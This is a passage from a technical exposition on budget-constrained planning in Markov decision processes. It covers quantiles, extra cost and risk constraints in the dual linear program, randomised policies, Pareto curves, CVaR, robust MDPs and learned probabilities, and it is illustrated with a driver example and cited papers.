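Rounding costs up and down also gives upper and lower bounds on quantiles. With a unit of 1,000 millilitres and p = 0.9, rounding up gives a quantile of 7 units, so 7,000 millilitres are enough. Rounding down gives 5 units, so the driver needs at least 5,000. A unit of 100 millilitres narrows the range to 5,100 to 5,300, and the true quantile is 5,200.

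Rounding an integer cost up adds at most u − 1 old units, so the total error depends on the number of steps. If no successful run has more than N steps with positive cost, the computed probability is at least the true maximum for a budget of r − N · (u − 1). In a model without cycles, N is less than the number of states. With at most 50 steps and a unit of r/5,000, rounding uses up less than 1% of the budget, and 5,001 levels are enough, however many digits r has. This is compatible with PSPACE-hardness, because the answer to the hard instances depends on whether a policy spends exactly B or one unit less.

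Coarser units don't help when the budget is large because the run needs many steps that each use little of it. In the coin example, every toss uses 1 from the budget. With a unit of 1,000, rounding up makes each toss use 1,000, so the computed quantile is 1,000 times too large, while rounding down makes each toss use nothing.

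## Adding limits on other costs and risks

A planner often has more than one requirement. For example, a delivery drone should arrive before its battery runs out and should seldom crash, and its operator may want to limit the average cost of a flight. The dual program can express limits on these other costs and risks because they can be calculated from its variables. Each variable y(s, i, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in the pair (s, i). The program with one variable x(s, i) for each pair cannot express these limits, because x(s, i) is only the best probability of success.

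### Two extra rows

Let cost(s, a) be a second cost, such as money, and let B be a set of bad states that a run cannot leave. The planner still maximises the flow into the goal within the budget, but adds one or both of these constraints:

- Σ cost(s, a) · y(s, i, a) ≤ C, so the expected second cost is at most C;
- Σ P(s, a, B) · y(s, i, a) ≤ δ, so the probability of entering a bad state is at most δ.

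Both sums run over all s, i and a, and P(s, a, B) is the probability that action a leads directly from s into B. The constraints are linear because the costs and probabilities are known numbers.

If a run can leave B and enter it again, the second row limits the expected number of entries. This number is at least as large as the probability of entering B, so the probability also stays within the limit, but the constraint may be stricter than necessary. To limit the probability itself, the planner adds a flag to the state that records whether the run has already entered B, and counts only first entries.

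Suppose the driver with 5 litres accepts a breakdown with probability at most 0.05. Write f₅ and p₅ for the expected number of times the driver takes the ferry and the pass with 5 litres left, and f₃ and p₃ for the same numbers with 3 litres left. The program is:

maximise 0.5f₅ + 0.8p₅ + 0.5f₃ + 0.8p₃, subject to

- f₅ + p₅ ≤ 1;
- f₃ + p₃ ≤ 0.5f₅;
- 0.2p₅ + 0.2p₃ ≤ 0.05;
- all four variables are at least 0.

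Without the limit on breakdowns, the best plan is to try the ferry and, if it is not running, take the pass. This plan succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends in a breakdown with probability 0.1. With the limit, the solution is f₅ = 1 and f₃ = p₃ = 0.25. The driver tries the ferry and, if it is not running, tosses a fair coin to decide whether to try the ferry again or take the pass. This plan succeeds with probability 0.825.

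A limit on money works the same way. If the pass has a toll of 20 euros and the driver may spend at most 5 euros on average, the row is 20p₅ + 20p₃ ≤ 5. Dividing this row by 100 gives the row for breakdowns, so the solution is the same.

The new rows add up flows from all levels, so a solver can no longer finish one level before it starts the next. It can avoid this by replacing the limit on risk with a penalty. Suppose each breakdown carries a penalty of λ, measured in units of success probability. With 3 litres, the pass then has value 0.8 − 0.2λ and the ferry 0.5. For any fixed λ, the problem has no extra rows, and the solver can go through the levels in order. The pass is better when λ is below 1.5, and the ferry is better when it is above. At 1.5 they tie, and the coin toss mixes them so that the risk is exactly 0.05.

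### After the budget runs out

In the dual program, flow disappears when a run can no longer stay within the budget. This is harmless if only success matters, because such a run has failed anyway. But costs and accidents that happen later don't count toward the other limits.

Suppose the 5 litres are an allowance from the driver's employer, and the tank holds more. Under the policy with the coin toss, the ferry fails twice with probability 0.125. The driver then has 1 litre of the allowance left, and the flow stops. If the driver takes the pass anyway, the car breaks down in a fifth of these cases. The true risk is 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.125 = 0.075, although the program gives 0.05.

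To fix this, the linear program keeps an extra level, "budget exceeded", at which every action remains available. Reaching the goal at this level adds nothing to the objective, but second costs and accidents still count towards their limits. The balance constraints must also become equations so that no flow is lost, except at pairs where the system can stay forever without further cost or danger.

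The village is such an exception because the driver can wait there, so the maximum remains 0.825 as long as the driver does not take the pass after exceeding the allowance. But suppose the driver must cross that day, and only the pass is open after the second ferry. If the driver takes the pass with probability q at 3 litres, the breakdown risk is 0.1q + 0.05(1 − q). This is at most 0.05 only if q = 0, so the maximum falls to 0.75.

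In other systems, running out of a resource is itself a failure. For example, a drone crashes when its battery is empty, so the flow that exceeds its energy budget belongs in the row for bad states.

### Which limits need another counter

Limiting an expected cost does not require a second counter, because the expected total is the sum of each action's cost times its expected number of uses, regardless of how those uses are distributed across runs.

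Constraining the probability that a second cost stays within a bound requires a counter for that cost. Policies with the same expected cost can exceed the bound with different probabilities, so the program has to track how much cost each run has already accumulated.

A counter for a bound b takes b + 2 values, namely 0 to b and "exceeded". With n states and bounds b₁, …, bₘ, the unfolding therefore has about

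n · (b₁ + 2) · … · (bₘ + 2)

states. For 1,000 states, a time limit of 175 and an energy limit of 100, this is about 18 million. A third counter with a bound of 100 raises it to 1.8 billion. If the bounds apply to different goals, each state must also record which goals the run has already reached within their bounds.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Without extra constraints, there is always a deterministic optimal policy. A small example from the 2018 work on Storm shows how this changes with two objectives. From a start state, a run should visit s₁ and s₂. Each attempt to reach s₁ succeeds with probability 0.5, and each failure uses 1 unit of one resource and 2 units of another. The run must reach s₁ with at most 1 unit of the first resource and s₂ with at most 3 units of the second. Attempts to reach s₂ also succeed half the time, but they use none of the second resource,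 so the run can repeat them until one succeeds.

A policy that tries s₁ once and then switches to s₂ meets the two requirements with probabilities 0.5 and 1. A policy that tries s₁ up to twice meets each with probability 0.75, because two failures use 4 units of the second resource.

Now suppose the second probability must be at least 0.9. The policy with two attempts violates this limit, and the policy with one attempt gives only 0.5 for s₁. Following the one-attempt policy with probability 0.6 and the two-attempt policy with probability 0.4 gives

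0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.75 = 0.9 for s₂ and 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.75 = 0.6 for s₁.

The policy can make the random choice at the start, or only after a first failure.

Each extra limit adds a row to the linear program, so a vertex can have one more positive flow. With a single extra limit, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one pair of state and level, and only between two actions.

In an experiment in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, Xuan and Wang (2026) maximise the probability of completing one task while requiring another to succeed with probability at least τ. A finite part of a run must be enough to confirm that each task is complete, as with "visit A and then B". The state records progress on both tasks.

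Xuan and Wang prove that a policy with three modes is enough. The first mode balances the two tasks until the run completes either of them. The policy then switches to whichever of the other two modes maximises the probability of completing the remaining task. The linear program needs flow variables only before the switch. When flow reaches a state where one task is complete, the program multiplies that flow by the maximum probability of completing the other task, which an ordinary reachability computation provides.

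The test used a grid of 20 cells with barriers that trap the robot. The robot had to maximise the probability of visiting A and then B while visiting C with probability at least τ. This requirement made no difference for τ up to about 0.21, and no policy could meet it for τ above 0.64. Between these values, the balancing mode randomised in a single cell, and only the probabilities there changed with τ. Each linear program took about 0.002 seconds, but the test had only 120 combinations of cell and progress, so it is weak evidence of how long unfoldings with millions of pairs would take.

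The theorem also applies to reaching a goal within a budget, since a finite part of a run is enough to confirm success. It covers "return to base without an accident" for the same reason. It does not directly cover a requirement never to have an accident, because no finite part of a run can confirm that an accident will never happen.

### The case against randomising

*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) lists several objections to randomised policies. Engineers find such policies harder to debug because runs cannot easily be reproduced. Medical users often reject them, and manufacturers want all copies of a product to have the same design rather than a random one.

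Forbidding randomisation lowers the driver's maximum from 0.825 to 0.75, since trying the ferry twice is the only useful deterministic plan with a risk of at most 0.05. It also makes the computation harder. Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether a memoryless deterministic policy can meet two given requirements is NP-complete. If policies can use randomisation and memory, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives.

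Their proof uses the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a target z. For the numbers 2, 3 and 4, whose sum is 9, a run moves to one of three states with probabilities 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9, and in each state the policy chooses goal g₁ or goal g₂. The policy must reach g₁ with probability at least z/9 and g₂ with probability at least 1 − z/9. For z = 5, it can choose g₁ in the states for 2 and 3 and g₂ in the state for 4. For z = 8, no deterministic policy works because no selection adds up to 8, but a randomised policy can choose g₁ with probability 8/9 in every state.

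In practice, a mixed-integer program can search for deterministic policies. This is a linear program in which some variables must be integers. For reaching goals G₁ and G₂ with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the encoding of Delgrange and colleagues amounts to the following, with a variable d(s, a) that is 1 if the policy chooses a in s and 0 otherwise:

- Σₐ d(s, a) = 1 for every state s;
- vⱼ(s, a) ≤ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · vⱼ(t) for each goal j outside Gⱼ, where vⱼ is 1 in Gⱼ;
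- vⱼ(s, a) ≤ d(s, a);
- vⱼ(s) ≤ Σₐ vⱼ(s, a);
- vⱼ(s₀) ≥ pⱼ.

All values vⱼ lie between 0 and 1. The third line sets the value of every unchosen action to 0, so each state must have the same action for both goals. End components need further constraints, as they did in the program for the minimum probability.

Delgrange and colleagues implemented the method in Storm with the commercial solver Gurobi and computed the possible trade-offs for 13 benchmarks. Some models had tens of thousands of states, and the number of deterministic policies often exceeded 10^10,000. This scale is impressive for an NP-complete problem, but unfolding even a small model over a budget of a few thousand makes it much larger.

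Extra memory can partly replace randomisation. In one example, memoryless deterministic policies reach two goals with probabilities (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.7, 0.7), while a deterministic policy that remembers whether it has visited a certain state achieves (1, 0.8). A policy with memory can also use random events earlier in a run as its source of randomness, but matching the best randomised policy may require an arbitrarily large memory.

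### Limits that hold at every stage

A limit in the dual program applies to the average over all runs from the start. In the example with two places, a mission that draws the two-attempt policy reaches s₂ in time with probability 0.75, below the limit of 0.9. The limit still holds on average because missions that draw the safer policy reach s₂ in time more often.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a stricter constraint under which, after every possible history, the expected future cost must stay below a limit that depends on the current state. In their example, a robot enters a narrow passage near people. The risk from that point on must be acceptable, even if the average risk at the start of the mission was low.

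Suppose the driver's risk of a future breakdown must be at most 0.05 whenever the car is in the village. With 3 litres left, the driver may then take the pass with probability at most 1/4, instead of 1/2. This leaves part of the risk allowed at the start unused, and the best policy uses it by taking the pass with probability 1/7 with 5 litres left. The probability of success falls from 0.825 to about 0.789.

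Gan and Mandal find that this stricter requirement changes which policies are optimal. In their example, a run starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then moves to s₃, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in s₁ and 1 in the other states. A memoryless policy can never take the rewarding action, because it would also take it after s₁, which would break the limit there, but a policy that remembers the starting state can take it after s₂. Finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm can find nearly optimal policies that use the history.

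The algorithm computes, for each state, the set of pairs of expected reward and expected cost that some permitted policy achieves from there:

1. Start with a set that is certainly large enough for every state.
2. Keep a pair only if its cost is within the state's limit and some choice of actions, together with pairs from the next states' sets, produces it.
3. Repeat the second step until the sets stop shrinking.

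To make sure this process ends, Gan and Mandal round the sets to a grid, so that each iteration either removes at least one grid point or is the last. While the policy runs, it stores only a target pair. At each step, a linear program turns this pair into action probabilities and a new target pair for each possible next state.

The resulting policy earns a reward within ε of the best and exceeds each limit by at most δ. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model, 1/ε and 1/δ. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of costs. The published example has only 4 states and 5 actions. The method relies on discounting to keep totals bounded, so it does not directly solve the budgeted problem with undiscounted costs.

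### Pareto curves and the Mars rover

A planner who does not yet know which limits are reasonable can compute all the best trade-offs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves one objective without worsening another. The values of these policies form the Pareto curve. For the two places s₁ and s₂, the curve is the line segment from (0.5, 1) to (0.75, 0.75), and the values of the policy that achieves 0.6 and 0.9 lie on it.

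The planner finds the curve one point at a time. It chooses non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ and maximises w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities. This problem has a single objective, so some deterministic policy in the unfolding solves it. That policy's values of p₁ and p₂ give a point on the curve.

The one-attempt policy scores higher with weights 1 and 2 (2.5 to 2.25), and the two-attempt policy scores higher with weights 2 and 1 (2.25 to 2). The line through their two points corresponds to equal weights. With these weights the maximum is 1.5, which both policies attain, so no point can lie above the segment between them and the curve is complete. When there are more corners, the planner keeps choosing weights where the gap between the known points and the upper bound is large.

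Each weighted sum is an ordinary problem, so Storm can solve it one combination of levels at a time, storing a value for each objective. Errors grow more slowly than the number of combinations because each counter only moves in one direction, so a run passes through at most (b₁ + 1) + … + (bₘ + 1) combinations.

The 2018 work applies this to a Mars rover that has to plan a day of experiments. The experiments differ in their chance of success and in their time, energy use and scientific value, which are uncertain. The rover must return to base within 175 units of time and use at most 100 units of energy. One objective requires a scientific value of at least 100, and the other requires at least 140. A policy that aims for 140 takes more risks and may miss 100 too.

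With one counter each for time, energy and value, the unfolding would have up to 177 · 102 · 142 (about 2.6 million) copies of each state. All the scientific values in the model are even, so counting value in units of 2 would nearly halve this number.

*Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* argues that decision makers need to see more than the curve. The computation also produces the success probabilities for all the smaller budgets it passes through, and plots of these show how a policy behaves. For one of the rover's policies, extra time helps little when energy is low but a great deal when there is enough energy. An engineer could not tell from the curve alone that a larger battery might be more useful than more time.

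### Percentile queries

A planner can list several requirements and check whether one policy meets them all, without maximising anything. Randour and colleagues call this a percentile query. For example, one query requires a journey to take less than d₁ minutes in at least 50% of cases and less than d₂ minutes in at least 95%. Another requires punctual arrival in 95% of cases and fuel use below some limit in 50% of cases.

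Each requirement has its own probability, and different requirements may hold in different runs. If two requirements each hold with probability 0.9, the probability that both hold may be only 0.8. A planner who needs both in the same run has to define a single success condition that includes both, as with the combined budget and minimum.

In the unfolding, each requirement is one linear row. For the two time limits, a single counter up to the larger limit is enough, because the level on arrival shows whether the run also met the smaller one. Limits on different resources need separate counters, and this affects the running time. Randour and colleagues give these bounds for non-negative costs:

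| Requirements | Time as the model grows | Time as the query grows |
|---|---|---|
| One | polynomial | pseudo-polynomial |
| Several on one cost, with the same goal | polynomial | pseudo-polynomial |
| Several on different costs | polynomial | exponential |

All three cases are PSPACE-hard. The query is usually short while the model is large, so Randour and colleagues consider the algorithms potentially practical, but even a single requirement takes a lot of computation when the budget has many digits. If costs can be negative as well as positive, no algorithm can answer every query with several costs.

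### Avoiding the full unfolding

A good policy may visit only a small part of an unfolding with billions of pairs. Heuristic search exploits this by building the dual program only where it needs to. Planning researchers use it for constrained stochastic shortest path problems, in which one expected cost has to be as small as possible while others stay below limits. For a budgeted goal, it works as follows:

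1. Start with a program that contains only the initial pair.
2. For each pair at the edge of the program, use an optimistic estimate of the remaining success probability and of the remaining costs and risks.
3. Solve the program. If flow reaches the edge, add the edge pairs it reaches and their actions, and solve it again.
4. Stop when no flow reaches the edge.

The estimates must never be too pessimistic. A simple choice is the maximum success probability without a budget, together with the minimum expected second cost and the minimum risk. The planner can compute these on the original model, without any levels. Optimistic estimates can only raise the program's maximum, so it is an upper bound on the true maximum. When no flow reaches the edge, the solution doesn't depend on the estimates and describes a real policy, which is therefore optimal. The method saves the most computation when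 the estimates quickly rule out large parts of the model. With poor estimates, it may solve many programs and build almost the whole unfolding.

Simulation avoids storing the states. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, pick deterministic policies at random and estimate all objectives from simulated runs. Each policy is represented by a 32-bit number, which a hash function combines with the current state to select an action without a stored table of actions.

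Each policy's estimates have margins of error, which form a box around its point. The method takes the most pessimistic corner of each box and connects the outermost ones. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, every trade-off in the resulting region is achievable by some policy. The method first discards weak candidates, then evaluates the rest with fresh runs to avoid favouring policies that were lucky in the earlier ones.

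D'Argenio and colleagues tested this on 34 models, and experiments took 16 seconds on average. On the largest model of one family, Storm ran out of memory after 23 minutes, while the simulations finished in 11 seconds. Trying many policies with a few runs each usually worked better than examining fewer policies more precisely. But different random seeds gave clearly different results on some models.

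In finite time, simulation can also show only that a trade-off is achievable, not that a better one is impossible, because it may never have sampled the best policies. It can therefore help find a controller, but it cannot bound the risk if an unknown environment makes the choices.

Budgets also make random sampling harder. If the state includes the level, the hash function chooses an action independently at every level, but good policies often use the same action over long ranges of levels. If a policy has to choose correctly between two actions in 100 pairs of state and level, a random policy gets them all right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and there are only 2³² policies to try.

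## What the guarantees cover in safety-relevant planning

The solved program gives the start state the value p* = x(s₀, r). If the model is correct, the extracted policy reaches the goal within the budget r with probability p*, and no other policy does better, even if it randomises or remembers the whole history. If the environment makes the choices and G is a set of bad states, p* is the highest probability with which the environment can cause a run to reach G within the budget. An approximate solver gives p* only up to a numerical error, which has no guaranteed bound without a certificate.

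### Single runs, repeated runs and averages

The guarantee does not ensure that any single run succeeds. The driver with 5 litres arrives with probability 0.9, so one trip in ten fails on average, and the probability that ten independent trips all succeed is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. For a 0.95 probability of completing 1,000 independent missions without a failure, a system needs a success probability of about 0.99995 per mission.

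A limit on the expected cost says much less about the budget. If the cost is never negative and its average is at most C, Markov's inequality gives

P(cost ≥ kC) ≤ 1/k,

because runs that cost at least kC contribute at least kC · P(cost ≥ kC) to the average. No better bound follows from the average alone, since a policy that costs kC with probability 1/k and nothing otherwise attains it. A driver who tries the ferry until it runs uses 4 litres on average. Markov's inequality shows only that such a trip uses 6 litres or more with probability at most 2/3, while the true probability is 1/4. To push the bound down to 0.1, the average would have to be 0.6 litres, which is less than a single attempt uses.

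*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly points out that a policy can meet a limit on expected total cost and still take unsafe actions at individual steps. It proposes a filter that allows an action only if its immediate cost is below a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and time.

### Gambling near the threshold

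A failed run may exceed the budget by any amount, because the program gives every failure the value 0. In the example of Haase and Kiefer, the budget is 5 and the first step costs 1 or 3. The policy then chooses between a₁, which costs 3, and a₂, which costs 6 or 1 with equal probability. If the first step costs 3, 2 is left, and a₁ would exceed the budget by 1. The best policy therefore chooses a₂, which succeeds half the time and otherwise exceeds the budget by 4.

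| Policy in q₁ | Probability within budget | Average cost | Average excess | Highest cost | Average of the costliest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ with 4 left, a₂ with 2 left | 3/4 | 5.25 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Always a₁ | 1/2 | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Always a₂ | 1/2 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 9 |

The best policy for the budget succeeds more often than always taking a₁, but its average excess is twice as large. Randour and colleagues say the threshold problem is preferable for risk-averse planners. They are right if any late result is worthless. If the budget limits a radiation dose, a small excess is much better than a large one, so the policy that maximises success within the budget is the wrong choice.

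Once the goal can't be reached within the threshold, every action has value 0, so a solver may return any of them. For example, if the driver has more fuel in the tank but only 1 litre left of an employer's allowance, which is too little to reach the goal, the policy may have the driver risk a breakdown on the pass instead of waiting.

### Four remedies and their price

The simplest remedy is a fallback policy, such as waiting for help, for all pairs with value 0. It does not lower p*, because these pairs contribute nothing to it, but it starts too late to prevent gambling. The controller can switch earlier, when the success probability falls to some limit. This lowers the overall success probability by at most the limit times the probability of switching. In the example, switching to a₁ at a limit of 1/2 lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2, which equals the maximum loss of 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4.

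A second objective, applied only to policies that attain p*, does not lower the probability of success either. On one of the frozen-lake grids of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, it cut the average length of successful runs from about 149,000 steps to about 13. However, a second objective can only choose among tight actions. With 2 left, a₂ is the only tight action, so a second objective cannot avoid the gamble.

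The second objective may have no optimal policy if later costs count for less, as Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021) show in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*. In their example, staying put is free and moving to the goal costs 1. Suppose each step's delay multiplies the cost by 0.9. An agent that moves with probability 0.01 per step has an expected discounted cost of about 0.092, and one that moves with probability 0.001 has a cost of about 0.0099. Both reach the goal with probability 1. Any smaller positive probability lowers the cost further, but an agent that never moves fails to reach the goal. Savas and colleagues prove that a policy with a cost arbitrarily close to the infimum always exists and is easy to compute. Finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is harder, because deciding whether one keeps the cost below a given limit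 is NP-complete.

A hard cap limits the excess in every run. The planner first finds all pairs from which some policy is certain to keep the total cost under the cap, and then permits only actions that always lead to such a pair. In the example, 6 is the lowest cap that any policy can guarantee. That cap rules out a₂ with 2 left and lowers the success probability to 1/2. The probability returns to 3/4 only when the cap is at least 9, which is too high to restrict anything.

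Conditional value-at-risk is a compromise between a hard cap and an average. For a fraction t, it is the average cost of the costliest fraction t of runs. The last column of the table gives it for t = 1/4, and always taking a₁ minimises it. With t = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as t approaches 0 it approaches the highest cost. If every policy reaches the goal with probability 1, the smallest conditional value-at-risk equals

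the minimum over all v of v + (1/t) · (smallest expected excess over v).

The unfolding gives the smallest expected excess for each v. Once a run's cost exceeds v, all further cost adds to the excess, so the planner minimises the expected cost from there and needs no more levels. In the example with t = 1/4, v = 5 gives 5 + 4 · 0.5 = 7, and v = 6 gives 6 + 4 · 0 = 6, which is the minimum.

*On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) also uses a copy of the states for each accumulated cost up to a bound, which takes pseudo-polynomial time. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) gives an exponential-time algorithm for MDPs, while for Markov chains a polynomial number of arithmetic operations is enough. According to *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, deciding whether the conditional value-at-risk can meet a given limit is at least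 as hard as the Positivity problem if costs can be negative. For reachability and long-run averages without a budget, *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) finds that limits on the conditional value-at-risk of one quantity do not make the problem harder, but limits on several quantities make it NP-hard.

### Errors in the transition probabilities

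The remedies so far assume that the transition probabilities are right, but in practice these probabilities often come from measurements. Suppose that each action's true distribution is within ε of the model's in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a run has at most H steps, then any policy's true success probability differs from its success probability in the model by at most Hε.

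To see why, fix a policy on the unfolding. Let v_k and w_k be its success probabilities in the two models with k steps left, and let d_k be the largest difference between them over all pairs. For every pair,

v_k − w_k = Σ P · (v_{k−1} − w_{k−1}) + Σ (P − Q) · w_{k−1},

where the sums run over the next pairs. The first sum is an average of differences, so its size is at most d_{k−1}. The size of the second is at most ε, because w_{k−1} lies between 0 and 1. Therefore d_k ≤ d_{k−1} + ε. With no steps left both models agree, so d₀ = 0 and d_H ≤ Hε. *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (2017) similarly adds an error term at every step to bound the reachability probability of a system from an approximate model.

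Suppose a mission takes at most H = 50 steps, the model gives p* = 0.97, and ε = 0.001. The extracted policy then succeeds with probability at least 0.97 − 50 · 0.001 = 0.92 under the true model. The best policy for the true model may do better, but the upper bound on its success probability is 0.97 + 0.05 = 1.02, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. In general, the extracted policy's success probability is at most 2Hε below the true optimum.

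The bound can be almost exact. If the failure probability of each of the 50 steps is 0 in the model but 0.001 in reality, the success probability is 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951 instead of 1. In other cases the bound overestimates the loss. If both of the driver's routes are 0.05 less likely to work than in the model, the plan for 5 litres succeeds with probability 0.45 + 0.55 · 0.75 = 0.8625. This is 0.0375 below the computed 0.9, while the bound allows a drop of 0.1.

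Zero-reward cycles can make H infinite even when the budget is small. The expected number of steps can then replace H, provided that runs end with probability 1. The earlier zero-reward action, for example, succeeds with probability 0.003, fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise changes nothing. Repeated until it succeeds or fails, it takes 250 tries on average and succeeds with probability 0.75. If the true probabilities are 0.002 and 0.002, ε is only 0.001, but the success probability falls to 0.5, a drop of exactly 250 · 0.001. The planner can find the expected number of steps by adding up the flows in the dual program's solution.

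A planner can also check which probabilities matter most. Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, compute condition numbers for Markov chains, which measure how strongly a small error in a parameter changes a reachability probability. In the driver's plan, an error in the ferry's probability changes the probability of success by 0.2 times its size, and an error in the pass's probability by 0.5 times its size, so measuring the pass more often is more useful. These estimates are accurate for small errors. For errors of 0.05 in both probabilities, the estimated drop is 0.035 and the actual drop is 0.0375.

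### Planning against a range of probabilities

A robust MDP gives each action a set of possible distributions, called its uncertainty set, instead of a single one. The planner maximises the probability of success under the worst choice from these sets. For the budgeted problem, the value of an affordable action is

the minimum, over all distributions P in the set for (s, a), of Σₜ P(t) · x(t, i − rew(s, a)),

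and x(s, i) is the largest of these minima. If the ferry runs with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 and the pass works with a probability between 0.75 and 0.85, the robust value for 5 litres is 0.8625. The best plan is the same as before.

This definition assumes an adversary picks a distribution separately at every step. In the unfolding, the ferry's probability could then differ between the first and second attempts, even if the real ferry has one fixed but unknown probability. The robust value is therefore never too high, but it can be too low. In the driver's case it is exact, because lower probabilities are worse at every reward level.

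The usual linear program cannot be used directly. The maximum over actions requires x(s, i) to be at least the worst-case average for each action, so P would also become a variable and the constraint would contain products of P and x. Recent papers avoid this problem in different ways, and only some of their results apply to reachability.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, cover reachability, safety and more general properties of infinite runs, for uncertainty sets that linear inequalities describe. For a fixed policy, they find the worst case with a linear program of polynomial size. Its variables are the expected number of visits to each state, X(s), and the expected number of moves from s to t, F(s, t). For a ferry that runs with probability between 0.45 and 0.55, the constraint is

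0.45 · X(village) ≤ F(village, town) ≤ 0.55 · X(village).

The unknown probability is F divided by X, but multiplying by X keeps the constraint linear. The method finds the best policy by alternating between this evaluation and improving the policy. Both the planner and the adversary have optimal deterministic memoryless policies. Deciding whether the value reaches a given number is in both NP and coNP. For general properties of infinite runs, this decision is at least as hard as a class of stochastic games with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

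These results apply to a budget through the unfolding, which pairs each state with a reward level, but the tested models were small. With a time limit of 120 seconds, the method solved inventory models with up to about 1,200 states. A limit of 1,200 pairs would allow only 12 states with 100 levels each. An alternative that turns every extreme point of an uncertainty set into a move in a game timed out on inventory models with a few hundred states. On frozen-lake grids, where an action has at most three outcomes, the game was about ten times faster than the method and handled more than 10,000 states. If there are no zero-reward cycles, the planner can avoid the harder problem by going through the levels in order and finding each action's worst distribution separately.

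Other results concern discounted reward only. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) constructs a single linear program that encodes the successive rounds of policy iteration. Its solutions give the exact robust value and all optimal memoryless policies. The program's size is proportional to the smallest T with γᵀ < (1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. T is 29 for γ = 0.9, 528 for γ = 0.99 and 7,598 for γ = 0.999. No such T exists for reachability, which has no discounting (γ = 1). Zhong and Ye also show that, for a fixed discount factor, any strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programs would give one for this whole class of robust MDPs.

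*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) shows that evaluating a fixed deterministic policy takes polynomial time for discounted reward, and that deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is in NP. If the uncertainty about different actions in the same state is linked, the best policy may need to randomise, and the paper's upper bound rises to PSPACE. For uncertainty sets with curved boundaries, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) leaves a gap between the known lower and upper bounds.

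### Probabilities learned from data

A guarantee based on data contains two probabilities. For example, "with 95% confidence, the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.88" means that the sampling procedure produces a false bound in at most 5% of cases. The 5% does not measure how likely this particular bound is to be false.

For an action with two outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality shows that n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations are enough to estimate the outcome probabilities to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. If the driver wants to know the success probability to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, the two random steps in the plan allow an error of 0.01 for each route. Each estimate may miss that range with probability 0.025, which requires about 22,000 observations of each route. For a mission of 50 steps and a total error of 0.01, ε must be 0.0002, and a single action needs about 46 million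 observations at 95% confidence. The Hε bound is often too cautious, so planners can usually get a tighter bound by computing a robust value from the estimated ranges.

Sampling can also miss a transition. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) therefore divides the permitted error between inaccurate estimates and unseen transitions. If every possible transition has probability at least p, the chance of missing a particular one in n observations is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, the bound is about 0.05.

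*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that, without a known lower bound on the transition probabilities, samples alone cannot in general certify that a policy reaches the goal with probability 1. However many runs succeed, there might be a transition to a trap that is too rare to have appeared in them. With a known lower bound, a certificate can be based on the expected time to reach the goal.

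Checking the data repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once, so the planner may stop at any time.

### Remaining budgets in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning finds a policy from experience instead of from a known model. Several methods add the remaining budget to the state, as the unfolding does. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes some of them, including Sauté RL, which uses the remaining safety budget to aim for policies that stay within the limit with probability 1, and Simmer, which varies the budget during training. The paper's own algorithm learns in a single unending run. Its total violation of the cost limit after T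 steps grows roughly like √T, so the average violation per step tends to 0, but the algorithm exceeds the limit while it learns.

Subtracting each cost from the budget is correct for the threshold problem, because success depends on the total cost of each run. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) explains that this can go wrong when the limit applies to an expected cost. Suppose the limit is 5 and an action leads with equal probability to a state where the run must incur a cost of 10 or to one where it incurs none. The expected cost is 5, so the action is permitted. But if the run reaches the first state, the remaining budget is still 5 and every available action exceeds it.

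Brahmanage and Kumar instead set the new budget to the lowest expected cost from the new state plus the slack in the old budget. In the example there is no slack, so the budget becomes 10 after the unlucky outcome and 0 after the lucky one, for an average of 5. They prove that every policy that stays within these budgets meets the limit on expected cost. The guarantee does not cover single runs, because unlucky runs get a larger budget.

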